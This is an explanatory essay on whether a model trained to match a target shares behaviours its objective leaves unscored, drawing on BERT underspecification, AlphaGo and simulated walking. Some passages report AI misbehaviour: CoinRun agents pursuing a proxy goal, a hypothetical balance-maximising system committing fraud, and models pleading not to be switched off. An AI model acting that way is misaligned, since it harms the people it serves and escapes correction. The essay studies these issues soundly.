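# Should a model trained to match a target be expected to share behaviours its objective leaves out?

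## The inference from a trained behaviour to an untrained one

In machine learning, developers automatically adjust a program, over and over, until its outputs come close to examples of what they want, rather than writing out the rules for a task. Developers adjust large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text, most of it written by people. The resulting programs write much as people do, and anyone who talks to one for a while is likely to wonder what else about it is like a person, such as whether it wants things, can get angry or would protect itself.

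People have long taken speech as a sign of everything else that is human. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open the chapter on large language models in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the legend that Michelangelo found his Moses so lifelike that he tapped it on the knee and commanded it to speak. They call language "the mark of humanity and sentience". Michelangelo expected speech from a lifelike body, and chatbot users reason in the opposite direction, from speech to other human traits. But people also walk, and nobody expects a language model to walk because it writes well. So the inference fails in at least this case, and the reason it fails may or may not apply to wanting and anger.

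The *target* is the system or data source whose outputs a model is trained to reproduce, which in this case is human writers.

1. The target does A and B.
2. Developers trained a model to match the target on A.
3. The model does match the target on A.
4. So the model will do B.

If the trained behaviour (A) is writing and the untrained one (B) is walking, the premises are true but the conclusion is false. The conclusion is probably true if A is writing essays and B is writing letters to the editor.

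Philosophers call this an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form, in which one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has a further feature, so the other thing is inferred to have that feature too, or one like it. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the strength of that support varies enormously. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a synthetic compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed correctly that it might also dull pain. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid thought it not unreasonable that other planets had inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and several have moons. Schaumann's analogy is stronger because of what Mary Hesse called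 the vertical relations, the connections among the features within each thing. A curled tail and dulled pain plausibly come from the same action of the drug on the body, while having a moon has no such obvious connection with having inhabitants.

Step 2 differs from both examples because the resemblance was produced on purpose. The curled tails were a clue to how meperidine worked because nobody made the drug to curl tails. Language models are made to produce text, and that alone could account for their good writing. The resemblance therefore gets less weight in a calculation of the probabilities than it would in an untrained stranger.

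### What training measures

A *model* here is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. Its *parameters* are the numbers that determine which function it is. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) gives the example of a simple model with one parameter for the effect of temperature and one for the effect of rainfall. Neural networks, which include language models, have millions or billions of parameters. The *training data* are the examples that developers want the function to fit, and the *loss* is a number that measures how badly it fits them.

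For a language model the data are text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is the set of all parameters and N is the number of tokens. A position adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. *Gradient descent* then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in its direction, and repeats.

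Some training replaces worked examples with a *reward*, a number that depends on how well the model's action turned out. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis illustrates this with a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games without being shown how. In each situation, the program estimates how much each available move will add to the score, now and later. It usually takes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes a random one, and then corrects its estimates based on what happened.

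In the same essay, Davis mainly objects that people discuss loss functions as though these had content of their own, and asks, "Mean squared error of what?" With the same type of loss, training on one dataset produces a model that reads handwritten digits, and training on another produces a language model. This report therefore uses *objective* to mean the loss or reward together with the data or environment on which developers compute it. A behaviour is *scored* if doing it better or worse changes the objective's value during training, and *unscored* if the objective never measures it, whether or not the target has it.

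A claim that training left out a behaviour has to specify which stage of training it means, because there are usually several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes *pre-training* on a very large amount of data, which gives a base model general knowledge, followed by *fine-tuning* on smaller, curated material, which adapts it. A behaviour that goes unscored in fine-tuning may well have been scored in pre-training. A later stage can also reward behaviour that pre-training did not. In 2022, *Language Models as Agent Models* could still say that a language model is not trained to accomplish any goal beyond predicting the next word, but developers have since added rewards for solving mathematical problems, among other things.

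### Four kinds of absence

A behaviour can be missing from an objective in different ways, and they do not weaken the inference equally.

The clearest reason a model may not share an untrained behaviour is a *missing output*, meaning the model can produce nothing that would count as the behaviour. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, says that testing whether a text model can pick up a cup of coffee would be absurd, like asking people how high they can levitate. More training on text would not help, because the model has no arm.

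With a *missing example*, the model could produce the behaviour, but the data contain no instance of it. For example, text from before 1900 contains no computer programs in modern languages. A language model trained only on that text could still write one with the right parameters, because the characters it can output are enough to spell one out.

A *missing score* is less obvious and very common. To turn a base model into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on user prompts paired with good responses, and they normally set the loss on the prompts to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to answer, and that scoring the prompts could make it memorise them. The prompts are in the data, but the loss at this stage doesn't measure how well the model predicts them.

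Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested that practice by giving prompts and responses separate weights in the loss, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They fine-tuned 525 models from five base models of roughly one to eight billion parameters, using three datasets. In some runs the responses had a weight of zero, so only the prompts counted towards the loss. Many of the resulting models still followed instructions better than their base models. The base models had presumably seen plenty of questions with answers during pre-training, so fine-tuning on prompts may have drawn out something they could already partly do.

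In the last kind, *description only*, the data describe the behaviour but don't contain it. For example, a novel in which someone crosses a moor contains only sentences about walking. Training scores the model on those sentences, so it gets good at describing how people walk. How much more it learns has to be tested. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales measured things such as how exciting a word is. Others concerned the senses or movement, such as how much one experiences "flower" through actions of the torso.

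The models' ratings correlated well with people's on most of the scales unrelated to the body, and less well on the sensory and movement scales. In comparisons with individual people, a model agreed with a person at least as well as another person did in 16 of 28 cases on the non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. Written descriptions probably leave out part of what people know from having bodies, which would explain the gap. A missing output cannot explain it, because the models could give every rating as text. These models are several generations old, and those also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales, so the size of the gap may change.

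A text model by itself has no output that can move a body, and its training data only describes walking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly lists language systems and robotics systems as separate types of AI. But whether a model has such an output depends partly on the equipment around it. In *Prompt a Robot to Walk with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a simulated four-legged robot and got the robot to walk without fine-tuning the model. GPT-4 wrote target positions for the twelve joints as a row of numbers. The researchers had to supply a simulator, a controller that turned the numbers into movement, and a prompt that began with steps recorded from a program trained to walk. This setup gave the model the missing output. At most, the model still lacked examples of walking in its training data, and the prompt made up for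 those.

The walking example is of limited use in arguments about other human traits, because much of its persuasiveness comes from the model's lack of legs. A language model can flatter, threaten and plead not to be switched off in text, and people have written many examples of all three. Someone who doubts that a model will show these traits needs a reason other than its lack of legs.

### Ability, disposition and inner state

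"The model will do B" can also mean either that the model is able to do B or that it tends to do B. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition of ability on which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A model that writes a convincing angry letter whenever a user requests one has the ability to write angry letters, but we can't infer from this how often it writes them unasked.

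That is a matter of disposition, which researchers who test AI systems usually call propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how propensity differs from capability with a system that must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. The red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101. A system with even a slight bias towards red picks the wrong pot, though it may be able to tell which number is larger. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger bias makes the system pick red.

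Their mathematics follows the same thought. In the usual model of ability the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a disposition they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

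*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) starts from the position that a task's demands and a system's capabilities are not enough to predict what the system will do. In its model, success is likely only while the disposition θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, with A scaling the peak to 1. The researchers pushed models from six families towards more or less of several dispositions, such as aversion to risk. Dispositions estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and ability and disposition together predicted it better than either alone.

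Inner states, such as the anger a person feels while writing an angry letter, are a different case. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at it without getting drunk. They argue that if someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would lead away from drunkenness, because a drunk actress would confuse the drunks with one another. Similarly, they say a model that learns to predict how Alice behaves in a rage can imitate the rage without being angry.

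The cases of drunkenness and anger are not quite alike, however. Drunkenness would raise the loss, so training would work against it rather than merely leave it out. It is less clear that a trace of anger would make predictions worse. For anger, Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that people predict each other by using their own brains as a template, which works because human brains share a structure, whereas a language model starts training without such a template. This is a reason to doubt that the model would share the anger it predicts, but it does not settle the question. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* lists further differences (no natural selection, usually no body, the possibility of running many copies at once) but warns against treating them as proof that a model has no inner life.

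Training also affects ability, disposition and inner states differently. A next-word loss directly scores ability in writing. It also scores disposition within a context, since a model that predicted angry text after every polite opening would do badly on real letters. It doesn't score inner states, so any that a model has result from how it came to produce the outputs that were scored.

### What is at issue

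The dispute is about how much leaving B unscored in training lowers the probability that a model that matches its target on A also does B. It also matters whether such a model, with B unscored, is any more likely to do B than a model that never learned A. If it is not, step 3 does not support step 4.

A model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, describes systems that answered expert questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture, which a person with that expertise could almost certainly do. Observations like this are evidence against assuming that abilities found together in people will also be found together in a model, though newer models may have closed this particular gap.

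None of this makes the probability zero. The runs in which Chatterjee and colleagues scored only the prompts show that a behaviour can improve even when the current training does not measure it. But a model that lacks the output B requires cannot show B until someone adds that output. For the other kinds of absence, the answer depends on what connects B to A inside the model, and a connection that holds in people may not hold there.

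## Why matching one behaviour says little about another

Someone who gets a fluent letter from a stranger can be fairly sure the stranger can walk, even if the letter never mentions it. Until recently, almost anything that could write a letter had a human body and brain, and most things with both can walk. The body and brain are the *common cause*, the shared factor that makes the two behaviours occur together in the target.

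A language model can write fluent letters because it was trained to, so its letters no longer indicate that the writer has a body. How much training weakens the inference from fluent letters to a body depends on a few probabilities.

### The letter in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 possible correspondents are people and the rest are machines. A person writes fluently with a probability of 0.95 and walks with a probability of 0.99. A machine walks with a probability of 0.02, because a few have legs. Before anyone trains the machines on text, a machine writes fluently with a probability of 0.001.

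Now a fluent letter arrives. About 950 of the people could have written it, and about 99 of the machines. The writer is therefore a person with a probability of 950/1,049, or about 91%. This is an application of Bayes' rule. With C for the common cause (a human body and brain) and W for fluent writing, the rule is

$$P(C\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(W\mid C)\,P(C)+P(W\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}=\frac{0.95\times 0.01}{0.95\times 0.01+0.001\times 0.99}\approx 0.906$$

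The chance that the writer walks is then 0.906 × 0.99 + 0.094 × 0.02, or about 90%.

Next, developers train the machines to write, and a machine now writes fluently with probability 0.95, the same as a person. The letter could have come from any of 950 people or 94,050 machines, so the probability that a person wrote it is 1%. The probability that the writer walks is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%.

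Only one number changed between the two versions. And 3% is also the chance that a correspondent picked at random walks, before anyone has read a letter, so the letter has become worthless as evidence about walking. What counts is how much more likely fluent writing is with the common cause than without it. That ratio was 950 before the training and 1 after it. In between, the letter is worth something:

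| Chance that a machine writes fluently | Chance that a fluent writer is a person | Chance that a fluent writer walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| 0.01 | 49.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

People use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will answer another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) surveyed people about what a model's performance on one question led them to believe about a different question, and trained a smaller language model to predict how those beliefs changed. People presumably learn to expect this from dealing with other people, in whom many abilities do go together.

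The 3% figure is low because few machines in the example have legs. If 60% of them had legs, a fluent writer would walk with a probability of about 60%, and the letter would still be no evidence that it walks. So an unscored behaviour can be quite likely in a model. The argument rules out only one reason for expecting it, that the model matches its target in something else.

The calculation also assumes that writing and walking are connected only through the common cause. That is accurate enough for those two, but it would be wrong for a model that uses the same parameters to produce both behaviours, because training one would change the other.

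A more serious difficulty is that training might itself produce the common cause. Suppose people show some other behaviour B because of a brain mechanism they also use when they write. Training on text cannot give a computer legs, but gradient descent might produce good writing by building something like that mechanism. Say it does so in 30% of cases, and that a model shows B with probability 0.99 if it has the mechanism and 0.02 if it doesn't. The chance of B is then about 31%, ten times the figure for walking. But the 30% would have to come from knowing something about how training works. It could not come from observing that the model writes well, since we have assumed that models without the mechanism write just as well.

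A resemblance that nobody aimed for would be better evidence of a shared mechanism, as the curled tails of Schaumann's mice were. A text model's loss never compares the numbers inside the network with brain activity, so if those numbers turned out to resemble brain recordings, that would be stronger evidence than any amount of good prose.

### What the loss leaves alone

The same conclusion follows from the mechanics of training. The smallest model that can illustrate it takes a number x and gives two outputs, a = ux and b = vx, where u and v are its only parameters. Let a stand for writing and b for walking. The target does both, with a = 3x and b = 5x, but developers measure only the writing:

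$$L(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(ux_i-3x_i)^2$$

Gradient descent changes each parameter according to how the loss would respond to it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i^2\,(u-3),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=0$$

With a single example, x = 1, and a step size of 0.25, each step halves the distance between u and 3. If u starts at 0, it goes to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on. If v starts at 0.2, it stays there. After training, the model writes almost exactly as the target does, but the way it walks hasn't changed.

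The unscored behaviour in this model therefore depends entirely on the starting value of v, its *initialisation*. If v had started at 5, the model would walk just like the target, but not because of the training on writing. Many real training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay would move v towards 0 regardless of how the target walks.

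Real networks rarely keep two behaviours in entirely separate parameters, and shared parameters are one of the main ways in which unscored behaviours do change. Another version of the argument does not need the parameters to be separate, however. Take any two models f and g that give the same output in every case that the objective scores. Then

$$f(x_i)=g(x_i)\ \text{for every scored } x_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad L(f)=L(g)$$

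If f and g agree on every case the loss measures, they have the same loss, however differently they behave in other cases. A low loss is therefore no reason to think the trained model is f rather than g.

Usually a great many models do equally well on a training objective, which is called *underdetermination*. For example, a function that takes twenty yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs. If developers train a model on a million of them, it could return either answer for each of the remaining 48,576 without affecting the loss. That leaves 2 to the power of 48,576 functions that fit the training data perfectly.

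In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the procedure that produces a model underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same expected loss on data like the training data. The procedure includes the data, the architecture and the final test. They compare underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For instance, p + q = 10 has infinitely many solutions, so the equation alone can't determine p.

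Developers normally test a model on data they held back from training. This catches a model that has memorised its examples, but the held-back cases come from the same source as the training cases. Two models that agree on everything that source produces will therefore get the same score, even if they behave differently on other cases.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a better-known problem, in which the training data favour the wrong model. They describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the marks helped predict the label. Any model that did as well as possible on those images had to use the marks, although in practice it would need to diagnose lesions that nobody had marked yet. One would expect every training run on such data to go wrong in the same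 way. With underspecification, the data favour neither the good model nor the bad one, so two runs of the same procedure can produce different models.

### Training the same model a hundred times

Two runs did differ in this way in an experiment that McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) describe in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT and used the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of a small final layer, which turns BERT's output into a verdict.

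All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples. Every model was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526. These results alone gave little reason to prefer one model to another.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs used to test whether models rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works on many ordinary pairs, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The 100 models got between 0% and 66% of such pairs right, while guessing would get half right.

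That range is much too wide to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences. Even with only 100 pairs, chance would typically move a score of 50% by about 5 percentage points. Models that had looked alike really did differ in something as basic as telling a subject from an object. The training data didn't penalise the shortcut enough to rule it out, and small chance differences in training determined how much each model relied on it.

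McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Weber and others that found the same pattern in 50 networks trained on an artificial task of replacing symbols. All scored above 99% on ordinary tests, but their scores on one altered test ranged from near 0% to over 90%. The task's designers had deliberately left certain examples out, which might explain the spread. The BERT runs are better evidence in this respect because they used ordinary English sentences that nobody had arranged to be ambiguous.

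*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the better BERT models used sentence structure, while the worse ones treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues, who found the two groups in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of parameter settings where the loss is low, surrounded by higher loss. Gradient descent moves downhill in small steps, so a model that has reached one basin tends to stay there. Since the 100 runs differed so little, the order of the examples or the starting values of one layer must have been enough to determine which basin a model reached.

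Some differences between runs mean less than these did, because they come mostly from having a limited test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of recognising paraphrases. Error rates on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. On an unlimited supply of similar sentences, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. So most of the smaller model's variation came from the limited set of test sentences, while most of the larger model's was real, and the larger model was the less consistent of the two. This experiment concerned scored behaviour, so it does not measure underdetermination in the sense that matters here. But it gives a reason to check whether a difference between runs comes from the choice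 of test sentences before drawing conclusions from it.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in systems of the quality that companies use for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting patients' health from their records. They retrained these systems with changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Then they ran *stress tests*, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test misses. A stress test might compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people, blur the images, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. They found evidence of underspecification in every application. Models that did equally well on the ordinary test differed on the stress tests. They recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that matters and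 that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee.

These results are from 2019 to 2023, and BERT is tiny compared with current chatbots. Its mistake about the doctor and the lawyer should not worry users of recent models. Current models train on much larger and more varied data, so their loss depends on many behaviours that BERT's fine-tuning data left open, and the 0% to 66% range is not an estimate of how much two of them would differ. But at any size, a loss depends only on the cases in its data. Size may change which of the models that are equally good by that loss training tends to reach.

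Different training runs can also produce the same behaviour even when the data doesn't determine it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents went to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

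A person watching the CoinRun agents during training would have said that they had learned to collect coins. Everything the agents had done fitted that description, but it also fitted the description that they had learned to reach the end of the level. CoinRun also shows that an outcome the reward leaves open need not be random. Something about the network, the game or the training method made the end of the level easier to learn as a goal. Getting the same result in every training run would therefore not have shown that the reward was responsible for it.

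### Winning at Go by half a point

In Go, the player with more points wins. To build its Go program AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of expert human players. It then improved the program through games against itself, in which the reward depended only on who won, so a win by 40 points counted the same as a win by half a point.

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the program wins with probability p, its expected reward is

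$$E[r]=p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

If a game-playing model is rewarded 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its objective leaves out the margin of victory. Suppose one move has a 0.97 probability of leading to a win by about 20 points, and another has a 0.98 probability of leading to a win by half a point. The expected rewards are 0.94 and 0.96, so the second move is better by this measure. The model may therefore give up about 19.5 points of margin to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point.

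Points still matter early in the game, when a lead protects against later mistakes. Getting ahead then raises the chance of winning, so the reward indirectly favours it. Once the win is nearly certain, extra points no longer help. The argument predicts only that the program will not try to keep points it can win without. It does not support the claim, sometimes made about AlphaGo, that the program plays random moves when it is far ahead.

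DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* does not discuss winning margins, so it can't confirm the prediction directly. It does describe a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players traditionally consider that a losing way to play, because it gives the opponent strength and influence in return for very little territory, in this case 4 points. AlphaGo was keeping White's stones apart, and went on to gain a winning advantage. This fits a program that accepts a poor local exchange if that helps it in the game as a whole, but strong human players make sacrifices too.

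The first game of AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, is a more relevant example. Andy Okun, reporting from the match in Wuzhen, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke Jie get to within half a point, the smallest margin the rules allow. One game is weak evidence, since it may simply have been close. But Leela Zero, an open-source program trained in a similar way, also tends to play inferior moves when it is ahead and often wins by a small margin.

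A Go program rewarded only for winning can throw away points in a game it has already won. Its strength at winning is little evidence that a late move is worth the most points, because the reward never measured how many points a move gains. Students who use the program as a teacher may copy these moves because they assume it plays like a human professional, whose winning moves normally also show how to get the most out of a position.

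DeepMind's article also says that AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, still usually plays the modern standard sequences in the corners. It departs from them in some positions, such as the family of sequences players call the Magic Sword. AlphaGo therefore kept some of its human habits even after its reward no longer depended on playing like a human. Those habits came from its earlier training, so someone who looked only at the final objective would have missed the reason for them.

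### Networks do generalise

If the data leave so much open, it may seem surprising that neural networks work on new inputs. A network that reads handwriting nearly always reads digits correctly, even when nobody has written them in quite that way before.

Davis considers it the big surprise of deep learning that networks with far more parameters than training examples can work well on other inputs. One would expect them to fit the examples and produce nonsense everywhere else. According to his essay, that does happen when a network has only slightly more parameters than examples, but much larger networks do better again. He attributes this to larger networks being able to represent algorithmically simpler functions that also fit the examples.

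*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, a talk from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describes a curve that goes through the training points but swings rapidly up and down between them. The speaker expects such a curve to do badly on new points, and says that a good one has to match our intuitions about what a well-behaved function looks like as well as fit the training data. The training points cannot rule out the swinging curve, because it fits them, so the speaker's expectation comes from a belief about what the world is usually like.

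Among models that fit the training data equally well, a network's architecture and training method tend to favour some over others. This tendency is the network's *inductive bias*. The data alone cannot lead a network to a suitable function, so when a network does well on new cases, its inductive bias has also contributed.

Researchers disagree about how well existing theory explains why neural networks generalise. Wilson's 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theories of statistical learning already account for the supposedly strange behaviour of large networks. His central idea is a *soft* inductive bias, which means that a learning method can allow complicated functions while favouring simpler ones that fit the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) states that a complete explanation of why networks generalise is still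 missing. It reports changing the inductive bias of networks by changing the activation function, the simple operation a network applies to numbers as they pass from one layer to the next. If this choice can change which functions a network tends to learn, we can't assume that every network favours the same kind of simplicity.

For some networks, researchers have worked out the inductive bias in detail. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* considers problems in which part of the range of possible inputs never appears in training. A small example shows what is at stake. Let each input be a pair of numbers x₁ and x₂, each either 1 or −1, and suppose that x₁ is always 1 in the training data. Then

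$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$$

are identical on every training example. When x₁ is −1, they give opposite answers every time.

Any function of inputs like these equals a sum of products of the inputs. The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it, so f has degree 1 and g has degree 2. For functions that depend on only a few inputs, the researchers offer proofs and experiments showing that several kinds of network, including some transformers (the architecture behind current language models), learn the function that fits the data while using higher-degree products as little as possible. In the small example, that function is f.

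This result lets one predict what a network will do in cases that its training never scored. But the prediction comes from research on the network, and would be the same whatever the target was like. A target that computes f and one that computes g would produce the same training data, yet the network will match the first on every unseen input and the second on none. So even when the inductive bias is well understood, one cannot infer that a model resembles its target in unscored cases without also knowing that the target's behaviour there is of the kind the bias favours.

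The argument also depends on how we define simplicity. The function that multiplies thirty chosen inputs together can be described in one short sentence, but it has degree 30, so it is very complicated by the measure above. The claim that networks learn simple functions therefore doesn't settle whether they learn this one unless we specify which measure of simplicity we mean.

### What the data can predict

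Davis and Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment, disagreed about how much of a model's behaviour one can predict from its training data. Davis was objecting to Yudkowsky's warning that training an AI on an exact loss function does not give the AI an internal representation of that loss to keep pursuing in new situations. Davis accepts this but asks why anyone would want it to be otherwise. If you fit a straight line to some points by minimising the squared error, the line contains nothing about minimising squared errors.

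He thinks one should look at the data instead, and gives an example in which things go badly even though the model generalises as expected. Suppose a developer trains a network to estimate how much each possible action will add to a bank balance, and a system chooses actions using those estimates. If fraud increases the balance, the system will commit fraud. This can happen without the network developing a mysterious goal, because the developer measured only the balance.

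In a comment on the essay, Demski agreed that a trained model need not pursue its loss, but argued that Davis had skipped the hard part. A loss and its data together define good performance, and a perfectly trained model would be optimal by that standard on the training cases. But people want to use models on other cases, where training has not selected for any particular behaviour and they have to trust the model's inductive biases. Another commenter was sympathetic to a related argument by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, that if an agent never took a certain drug in training, there is no particular reason to expect it to want the drug later, even if it understands that taking it would bring a very high reward.

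Davis's advice works well when there are relevant data. For example, we can check whether a language model's training text contains letters, opinions and newspapers. It does, so a model that predicts that text well will probably be able to write letters to the editor. The bank example works the same way, because the developer's measurements included the balance.

For an unscored behaviour, there may be nothing comparable to look at. Reading more examples in which x₁ is 1 will never show what the target does when x₁ is −1. Demski's objection applies fully in such cases. Davis's explanation of generalisation also relies on an inductive bias, since he says large networks generalise because they can reach simpler functions, so the two are closer on this question than the exchange suggests. Both accounts need the inductive bias for any case the data don't cover, and the remaining question is how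 well anyone knows what that bias is.

Philosophers of science have made a similar point about machine learning as a whole. Andrews (2025) argues that every conclusion scientists draw from data with these methods depends on some theoretical assumption, whether or not they notice it. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that such assumptions can be justified: scientists may reason from a network to the thing it represents if they chose the network's architecture to reflect what they already knew about that thing. For example, chemists know that rotating a molecule does not change its energy. If they build a network whose output cannot change when the molecule is rotated, they have good reason to trust it on orientations absent from its training data.

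Language models offer much less support of this kind. Developers use transformers mainly because they learn well from large amounts of text and run efficiently on the available chips, not because of anything known about human anger or fear. Simplicity might still be a reason to expect a model to resemble people in behaviours that nobody scored, but it can also be a reason to expect the opposite. If a behaviour B needs machinery that doesn't help predict text, the simplest model that writes well lacks B. If B comes from machinery that the model needs for writing anyway, a model without B might need something extra to suppress it, in which case the simpler model would have B. Someone who expects B on grounds of simplicity has to show that the second case holds, and the quality of the model's writing can't show this because it is the same in both cases.

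## How walking appears when no one specifies it

Researchers have trained simulated bodies to walk using rewards that contain no term for walking. The rewards measure forward movement, and walking appears because a body with legs covers more ground by stepping than by staying still.

Although walking is not named in these experiments, it is still scored, because walking better raises the reward. A text model differs because walking better would not change its loss.

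### Rewarding forward movement

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies. The planar walker has two legs, six motorised joints and no way of moving sideways. The quadruped has eight such joints and the humanoid 21. A neural network received the angle and speed of every joint and the height of the ground ahead, and then set the torque (turning force) at each joint. For the humanoid, the reward at each time step was

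$$r=\min(v_x,v_{\max})-0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2)-0.05\,y^2-0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2+0.02$$

Here v_x is the speed along the course, v_y the sideways speed and y the distance from the centre line. The term in u grows with the effort at the joints. The researchers usually capped the speed reward, v_max, at 4 metres per second. The last 0.02 is a small reward for not having fallen over.

A humanoid that stands still on the centre line without effort gets 0.02 per step. At 1 metre per second it gets 1 − 0.005 + 0.02 = 1.015, minus a penalty for effort, and at 4 metres per second it gets 3.94 minus that penalty. Going any faster lowers the reward slightly. The formula has no term for legs or feet, but it's hard to see how this body could get near 3.94 without using them.

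The researchers specified a few things besides speed. The planar walker got a bonus for keeping its torso upright and a penalty when the height of its torso above its feet differed from a set value. In some of the humanoid runs, an attempt ended when the head dropped below 1.1 metres, which ruled out crawling. So walking was somewhat less spontaneous than it appears from the humanoid's reward formula.

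The bodies were trained on courses of hurdles, gaps, walls and low platforms, and the software generated a new course for each attempt. The planar walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls, although it was rewarded for moving forward. A body that stops at a wall gets no further reward for speed, so turning increases its reward for the same reason that walking does.

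A reward can reinforce a behaviour only after the behaviour has happened by accident at least once. If every hurdle is very tall, an untrained walker has practically no chance of clearing one. Heess and colleagues found that the walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles grew gradually than on courses that mixed high and low hurdles.

The humanoid's gaits often looked odd and varied a good deal between training runs that differed only in random seed. Some of the odd gaits were slower to learn or earned less reward, but others did just as well. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) cites this work as an example of unnecessary upper-body movement, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture.

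This is unsurprising given the reward formula. Suppose that flailing one arm adds 0.5 to the effort term. This lowers the reward by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per step, about as much as moving one centimetre per second faster would add. If the flailing helps with balance even a little, it may raise the total reward, and if it doesn't, there is only weak pressure in training to remove it. A prediction based on how people run would have been right that the humanoid uses its legs but wrong about its arm movements.

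### The character that would not throw

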